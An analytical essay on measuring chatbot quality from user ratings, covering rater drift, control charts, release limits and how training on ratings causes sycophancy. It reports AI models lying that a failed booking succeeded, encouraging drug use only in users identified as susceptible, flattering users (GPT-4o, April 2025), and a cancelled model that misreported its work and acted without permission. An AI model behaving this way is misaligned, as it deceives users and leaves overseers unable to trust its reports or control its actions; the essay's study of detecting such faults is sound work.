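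Chen and colleagues tested re-anchoring on 18 models with at least 10,000 votes each. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted this from the model's own results. Before the correction, "both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 models. The correction reduced the average trend from +1.40 points a month to +0.19, but four models still had a significant trend, three upwards and one downwards. A small trend remaining after re-anchoring therefore doesn't prove that a product has changed.

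Take the product whose rejection rate rose from 12% to 16%. Suppose the company also kept an old release as a frozen reference, and its rejection rate rose from 20% to 25% over the same months. The reference didn't change, so the team attributes its five-point rise to harsher raters. The product's rate rose by only four points, so the product improved by one point relative to the reference.

This conclusion depends on counting the drift in percentage points. In relative terms, the reference's rate rose by a quarter. If harsher standards raise every rate by that proportion, the product's rate should have gone from 12% to 15%, and the actual 16% means the product got one point worse.

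The Arena data don't show which method is better. The monthly rise was about the same for the weakest third of pairs (1.63 points) and the strongest third (1.75), which supports subtracting points. But the monthly rise was 2.12 points for pairs of models with downloadable weights, which voters rejected 23.2% of the time, and 1.41 points for dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions, which they rejected 13.0% of the time. This difference is closer to a proportional rise. A team can mostly avoid the problem by choosing a reference with a rejection rate close to the product's.

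The team also needs many ratings, because the result combines the errors of four separate rates. With 5,000 independent ratings per rate, the 95% interval for the one-point improvement runs from about one point worse to three points better. The team would need about 23,000 ratings per rate for the interval to exclude zero.

A company can freeze a model or its answers as a reference. An old model that still serves a small share of users receives the same new requests as the product, but those users get worse help, and a serving fault could affect the reference too. Saved prompts and answers also keep the task fixed, and a paid panel can rate them, but they go out of date because a correct answer about this year's tax rules will be wrong next year. The company should introduce each new reference some months before it retires the old one, to measure the difference between them.

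### When to report the raw figure

The adjusted figure shows whether the product improved by a fixed standard. The unadjusted figure, 16%, is the share of responses that disappoint users today. A user who expects more than they did last year can cancel a subscription even if the model hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both figures, since a measure of current satisfaction should change with users' needs.

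Votes may have become harsher because voters demand more or because they look more closely and notice more faults, and the Arena votes can't separate the two. If users have learned to check citations and now reject the invented ones, the old 12% was too low and the new 16% is closer to the true failure rate. The reference still shows how the product changed between the two dates, but it would be wrong to present the old figure as the product's real quality.

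### Cases in which the product did change

Complaints that a chatbot has got worse are sometimes correct. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early evidence, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that, in the first version of the paper, GPT-4 recognised 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June.

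A reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks. A further test with 500 composite numbers suggested that both versions were guessing. The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so the model's behaviour had changed, but it hadn't lost an ability.

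In the revised paper, half of the 1,000 numbers were composite, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. This result may conflict less with the reply's test than it seems to, because the reply's test excluded composites with factors below 30, while the revised paper drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of those end in an even digit or a five, so the March version could have identified them as composite without being able to test harder numbers.

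Whether GPT-4's code got better or worse depended on the metric. The share of its answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, the share of correct programs rose from 52% to 70%. The June version would have been much worse for a company whose software ran the answers automatically, but better for a programmer who copied out the code.

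Chen, Zaharia and Zou also measured how much answers vary by chance. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed. When they asked the same version twice, only 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, formalizes this check as a null test, which compares two samples from one unchanged model. The difference should be zero, and its spread shows the smallest real change the test can detect.

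Asking a model the same set of questions repeatedly gives a metric that doesn't depend on users' standards. *ChatLog* (2023) describes an early version of this method, which asked ChatGPT the same questions every month and every day. If a language model grades the answers, that grader has to stay the same throughout. Even then, as Kaplan points out, it can miss a change that falls entirely within its blind spots.

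The questions should also cover the settings people use. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice that was partly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked normal even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A team that tests only with reasoning on could miss such a change in the answers given to users who turn it off.

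### Faults that users noticed first

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in serving its models in August and September 2025. From 5 August, a bug sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Two more bugs began in late August, and one occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

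Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic had trouble distinguishing their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations hadn't detected the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially if users hadn't submitted them as feedback.

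An overall score could miss the first bug. If the bug cut satisfaction from 90% to 60% on the requests it affected, the overall figure would have dropped by only 0.24 points at first, and by 4.8 points in the worst hour. Some users were affected much more than others, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

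Complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 also had three separate causes, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, to shorten long waits.
- On 26 March it released a change that should have cleared old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, which made Claude forgetful.
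- On 16 April it added a length limit to the system prompt, which made the model worse at coding.

Again, neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems at first. The length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, the company ran a broader set of tests, and scores dropped by 3% on one of them.

The lower reasoning setting was a different sort of mistake. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and the company judged this a good trade. Users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the old setting on 7 April. Offline evaluation could not have settled the question, because the answer depended on whether users were willing to wait longer for better results.

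Sometimes complaints have both kinds of cause. In October 2025, OpenAI's team for Codex, its coding agent, investigated reports of declining quality, although its main product metrics showed no problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex Team, 2025) reports that the team found no single large fault, but did find slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug in under 0.25% of sessions that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence. People were also using Codex differently. More sessions had grown so long that the software had to summarise them, which made the model less accurate, and users were connecting more outside tools.

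The team found these causes by linking each complaint to the hardware that had produced the answer, and by checking whether users were less likely to return after using particular versions or servers. The same approach helped OpenAI explain a change in ChatGPT's vocabulary. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that the habit grew in later models without causing any evaluation to fail. When staff divided the responses by personality setting, they found that the "Nerdy" setting produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". Training had rewarded that personality for metaphors about creatures, and the habit had spread to the others.

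### Control charts

In both of Anthropic's cases, staff had trouble telling a real rise in complaints from ordinary variation. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, sets limits in advance on how much variation counts as ordinary. The analyst draws a centre line at the average rate from a stable period and adds a limit on either side. SAS's *PCHART Statement*, a statistical software manual, lists three standard errors as the default distance from the centre line to each limit.

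With an average rejection rate of 12% and 2,500 independent ratings a week, the standard error is 0.65 points, and the limits are about 10% and 14%. A week outside them calls for an investigation. Minitab's *Attribute Control Charts* puts the false-alarm rate of this rule at 0.27%, or about one week in 370.

Such charts detect large faults quickly but small ones slowly, according to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. If the true rejection rate rises from 12% to 13%, it will take 13 weeks on average for a point to cross the upper limit. Minitab therefore adds a second rule, which raises an alarm when nine points in a row fall on the same side of the centre line. In this example, the second rule has about an even chance of catching the rise within nine weeks.

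A cumulative chart is faster still. Each week the analyst adds the difference between the observed rate and 12.5% to a running total, resetting the total to zero if it falls below zero. With an alarm at 2.2 points, this chart would catch the same rise in about five weeks on average, and upward false alarms would be about as rare as with the three-standard-error rule.

Live ratings need wider limits than this calculation gives, because a news event or an outage can affect a whole week of ratings. When Chen and colleagues allowed for such weekly shocks, the standard error of their trend rose from 0.07 to 0.18. A team should therefore set its limits from the variation it has seen between stable weeks.

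Drifting standards cause a more serious problem. If they raise the rejection rate by 1.71 points a month, as on Arena, the expected rate for an unchanged product will pass the upper limit in about five weeks. The team can instead chart the gap between the product and a frozen reference, which removes the drift and any weekly shocks that affect both equally. The gap is noisier than a single rate, so if the reference has a 20% rejection rate and as many ratings as the product, the limits widen from about two points on either side to about three.

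To catch faults like Anthropic's first bug, the team also needs a separate chart for each group of servers and each app version. Each chart will have fewer ratings, so only severe faults will stand out. With 100 charts, the team should expect a false alarm about every four weeks.

### Chained comparisons

A company that tests every release against the one before it can also add up the results. If release 2 gets a thumbs-up share one point higher than release 1, and release 3 gets half a point more than release 2, the chain puts release 3 ahead of release 1 by 1.5 points. Each test compares two releases in the same weeks, so the drift in standards largely cancels. (The total doesn't correspond to any single standard, though, because an improvement worth one point to easily pleased users may be worth two to demanding ones.)

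The random error in the total grows with the square root of the number of tests. With 14,400 ratings per group and a thumbs-up share of about 90%, the 95% interval for one test is about ±0.7 points. After twelve such tests, the interval for the total is ±0.7 × √12, or ±2.4 points.

Errors that always go in the same direction add up faster. If a novelty effect raises each release's result by 0.3 points and then fades, a chain of twelve releases will overstate the total improvement by 3.6 points. Real losses can also build up unnoticed. If each release lowers the thumbs-up share by 0.2 points, and the company accepts any release shown to be less than one point worse than the last, twelve releases in a row could pass and leave the share 2.4 points lower.

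Testing the newest release directly against a much older one avoids most of this accumulation. With the same 14,400 ratings per group, the test measures the whole change to within 0.7 points. The company could run such a test after every four or five releases and compare the result with the chain's total. If the old release is also the frozen reference, the company only has to keep one extra model running.

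## Using ratings to train models and decide on releases

A frozen reference can show that raters have become harsher, but it can't show that a company has trained its model to please them. Once training rewards thumbs-up ratings, the thumbs-up share partly measures how good the model has become at getting them.

### Why training changes what a rating means

Suppose the chatbot writes four reviews of a cover letter, a reward model trained on users' thumbs scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to write reviews like the highest-scoring one. Suppose the score is the sum of a review's soundness and the warmth of its tone, which vary independently and by the same amount. On average, the highest-scoring review will be 0.73 standard deviations sounder than a typical one, and 0.73 warmer. If the reward model scored soundness alone, the highest-scoring review would be 1.03 standard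 deviations sounder. Training on thumbs would therefore give about 70% of the possible improvement in soundness, which is a good return on feedback that costs the company almost nothing.

The benefit shrinks as training goes on. The chatbot can only point out faults it can detect, so after many rounds its reviews may be about equally sound but still differ in warmth. Any gain in the score splits between the two qualities in proportion to their variances. If the standard deviation of soundness is now a quarter that of warmth, its variance is a sixteenth as large, and about 94% of the next gain comes from warmth. With a bad letter the two qualities also conflict, because praise is warmer than a list of faults, so training can raise the score by making the reviews less sound.

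A team can check for this problem before training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the model's highest-scoring answers. Suppose 20% of the chatbot's current reviews praise a seriously flawed letter, but 30% of the reviews in the top-scoring quarter do. Training on those scores will probably increase the share of reviews that praise the letter. In the paper's experiments, this kind of imbalance predicted which way a model's behaviour would change.

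The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a deeper form of sycophancy, in which the model builds an argument that fits the user's beliefs and leaves out the evidence against those beliefs, without openly agreeing. Counting compliments therefore isn't enough to find the sycophantic answers.

### What Meta's chatbot learned from hearts

Han and colleagues measured the effect of such training on Meta's live chatbot. Users leave hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, but the team's reward model predicted hearts well (a correlation of 0.95) before they trained any version to earn them. They then trained three versions that differed only in the weight given to hearts. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety had a weight of 0.3.

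| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts in the live test | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Messages with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is well established, with a 95% interval from 19% to 37%. The moderate version's interval is 1% to 19%, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one user can send many.

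Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so the chatbot learned to end conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye turn after turn. But farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" explain little of the gain. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to earn a heart. If that ratio held in the live test, the extra farewells account for about two of the 28 percentage points.

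Most of the rest probably came from tone. The responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and some of those users may have got the company they wanted. But the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so the increase in hearts is very weak evidence of better accuracy. Filtering out the farewells would have removed the most visible symptom but left most of the change in place.

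Han and colleagues thought the moderate version struck a healthy balance. They recommend using the hearts score to block bad releases only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety. They also suggest, but didn't test, rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high. This condition would prevent charm from making up for worse help, as it can in a weighted sum.

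### Models that learn which users to mislead

Worse, a model may learn to treat some users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest model, then trained it towards the best-rated ones and away from the worst-rated.

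In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket and couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. They tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users talked about temptations such as drug use and gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them. The original model had behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

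Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the second setting respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from background information about them, and it encouraged their drug use while giving everyone else sensible advice.

Averages would hide this. If satisfaction among those 2% rises from 80% to 95% and nobody else's changes, overall satisfaction rises by 0.3 percentage points, which looks like a small success. Standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also missed it, as the model's scores were no different after this training.

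The remedies only partly helped. Mixing in safety examples as up to 75% of the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better and stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings. But the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

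The main weakness of the study is that a language model played every user. Williams and colleagues concede that some of its reactions were unrealistic, but argue that it would be enough for a small minority of real people to react this way. That is plausible, given that Claude's users also gave higher ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs. Paid annotators are less exposed to this kind of targeting because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, whereas users reveal a lot about themselves as they talk.

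Later evidence from real products shows milder effects, such as Meta's cheerful goodbyes. But Meta averaged its results over all users or over types of conversation, so they couldn't have shown whether a chatbot misled only a few people. To check for this, a team has to compare how the chatbot responds to the same request from different kinds of user, particularly if it remembers earlier conversations.

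### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a release going wrong after training on ratings is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model by then. For each one, staff tested many small changes separately and then combined them. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, to memory and to how recent the data was, and it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

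At that time, the OpenAI tests that could block a launch mainly covered direct harms by malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mostly to track progress. Nothing in the launch process measured sycophancy, and nobody had asked the expert testers to look for it, although some were uneasy about the model's tone. The offline evaluations and the A/B test looked good, so OpenAI launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

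| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published its longer account |

The model had flattered people, but it had also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

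The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it partly measured thumbs-up ratings, which the model had just been trained to earn. A good result was likely whether or not the answers had improved. Only the testers judged the model by a different standard, so their vague remarks deserved more weight than the encouraging test results.

### What OpenAI knew about the cause

OpenAI could observe directly that the update was more sycophantic, that it included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that no launch test covered sycophancy. Its explanation of how the training caused this is much less certain, and the company called it an "early assessment". It believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse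 in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

It isn't clear how new the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were. OpenAI first described them as part of how it generally teaches its models, but its longer account describes them as an additional signal introduced with this update. Both could be true if the company had previously used the ratings in some other way.

The company could determine the cause by training a model with each of the eight possible combinations of the three changes and measuring sycophancy in each. Each change had looked beneficial individually, so removing one at a time might miss how they interact. The company's account doesn't describe an experiment that tests all the combinations. The results would show whether to drop the thumbs ratings from training or give them less weight. The cause matters less for the launch decision, because a sycophancy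 test would have caught the problem regardless.

Most of the changes OpenAI promised were about launches. It said it would let behaviour problems block a release, add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, try some models with volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first statement, OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise in either statement to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

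### Limits that can stop a release

The team behind the candid chatbot can do better by writing its release rules before it sees any results. It might require a new release to approve no more than 5% of seriously flawed cover letters, and to do no worse than the old release, within a small margin. The fixed limit stops small losses from building up over many releases. The comparison catches a release that is much worse than the previous one but still under the limit.

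OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains limits of this kind for dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, the company doesn't deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. But those thresholds concern what a model could help someone do, for example in a cyberattack, so a model that flatters users could stay below all of them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyber capability.

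Like a rating, a limit can lose its meaning if developers adjust a model until it passes, because they are then optimising for the test, even if the test never enters training. If ten candidates are all slightly too flattering and each has a 10% chance of passing by luck, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes. The team should therefore test the chosen candidate again on letters that nobody has used during development. In September 2026, OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra system card to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training.

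### When testers and ratings disagree

OpenAI promised to let a tester's impression block a launch, but didn't specify how strong the impression has to be. Experienced testers will find something odd about almost any new model, so the company would release very little if every remark could block a launch. But if it required testers to prove their concerns, it would repeat the mistake of April 2025.

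A workable compromise is to pause the launch when testers object, while the team tries to measure the problem. If testers think the new chatbot is too flattering, reviewers can compare the old and new releases' answers to 200 prompts and choose the more flattering answer in each pair, without knowing which release wrote it. If the releases are equally flattering, reviewers will usually choose the new one between 86 and 114 times. A count of 130 would confirm the objection. The test takes a few days. If the team can't find a way to measure the problem, whoever overrules the testers should record the reason and sign it.

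Ratings should carry more weight on things users can judge, such as tone, speed and needless refusals. Anthropic, for instance, shortened waits in Claude Code because it thought the speed was worth slightly worse results, then reversed the change when users disagreed. High ratings shouldn't override an expert's objection about accuracy, deception or safety.

Live evidence about harm is different from user approval, and a team can reasonably weigh it against an offline test. OpenAI did this when it launched the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol despite its worse score on simulated conversations about self-harm. Because such failures are rare, the team should launch only if the uncertainty interval for the live failure rate excludes a serious increase.

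### Rollout and rollback

Once a release has passed its limits, the team can give it to users in stages and decide beforehand what would make it go back:

| Stage | To continue | To restore the old release |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of users for four days | No serious fault in a daily sample of conversations | Harm flags 0.2 points above the old release's on any day |
| 10% of users for two weeks | Data rule out a fall of more than one point in the thumbs-up share, and reviewers find no rise in flattery | The same |
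| 95% of users for eight weeks | Ratings from a follow-up survey hold steady | The same |

If a classifier flags about 1% of conversations, and the team samples 100,000 a day from each release, chance alone will almost never produce a gap of 0.2 percentage points between the releases' flag rates. Engineers who see a gap that large can restore the old release before investigating, even if the thumbs-up share has gone up. Keeping 5% of users on the old release provides the comparison and keeps that release ready to take over.

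Releasing an update in stages limits how many people a bad one can reach, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so even a 1% stage would have covered about five million people. A slower rollout alone would not have helped much, because OpenAI had already tested the update on a small group and had looked mainly at whether they liked it.

The choice of early users also affects which faults developers find early. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users within days. Organisations may be good at finding faults in long technical tasks, but they are less likely to notice how the model talks to someone who is lonely or angry.

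Changing the system prompt is the fastest fix, as it was for OpenAI that Sunday night. But it also creates an untested release, so it should be a temporary measure until the old version is restored.

### Feedback kept out of training

The team also needs some feedback that never influences training. Holding out the ratings of, say, 5% of users shows whether the reward model has merely memorised its training ratings, but it can't detect flattery. Those users enjoy praise as much as everyone else, so flattery will raise their thumbs-up share too.

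It is better to evaluate the model with a different kind of judgement from the one used to train it. The company could train on thumbs ratings and keep two other measures for evaluation only: a survey that asks users a week later whether the advice held up, and expert reviews of randomly chosen answers. Suppose the thumbs-up share rises from 79% to 84% over several releases, while the share of people who still think the advice was good falls from 70% to 66%. This suggests that training has begun to reward something other than good advice, and the team should reduce the weight on thumbs ratings. Meta saw a similar warning sign with version 12 of its character chatbot, when engagement depth fell even though the reward model's score on user traffic had risen.

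Keeping the follow-up survey out of training means giving up answers that would probably make good training data. The company will be most tempted to train on them when the two measures give conflicting results, which is also when it most needs an independent one. If it does start training on the survey, it has to find a replacement first.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists three approaches: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. None of them measures users' approval, but they can still stop being independent checks on a model if developers train it against the same tests or monitors.

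### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in tests. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had planned to put it into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest about what it had or hadn't done and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

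Users might well have liked the model, because few of them would have noticed a skipped step or an unauthorised action. In April 2025 the company's only evidence against good ratings was its testers' unease. By September 2026 it had tests for the specific behaviour and was willing to give up a more capable model because of the results. That fits its promise to treat deception as a reason to block a launch.

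It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed a rule it had written in advance. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work. The news reports give no figure for that bar or for how far the model fell short. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which in two tests failed to mention obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra did. So the rule can't be that a new model must match the old one on every test, but outsiders don't know how large a decline OpenAI will accept.

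It is also expensive to discover a problem only after a model is finished and has to be cancelled. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the cancellation, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. For a model that learns from ratings, such a document could list every reward that comes from users and report whether flattering answers already score too well. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, likewise calls for alignment testing and close monitoring when staff begin using a model, before the public does.

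The company that wants to sell the model still makes all of these decisions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, also from November, in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire independently evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The arrangements include rules for settling disputes and publishing findings. Such assessors could check whether a release met limits the company had set beforehand, as long as they see the limits before the results come in.
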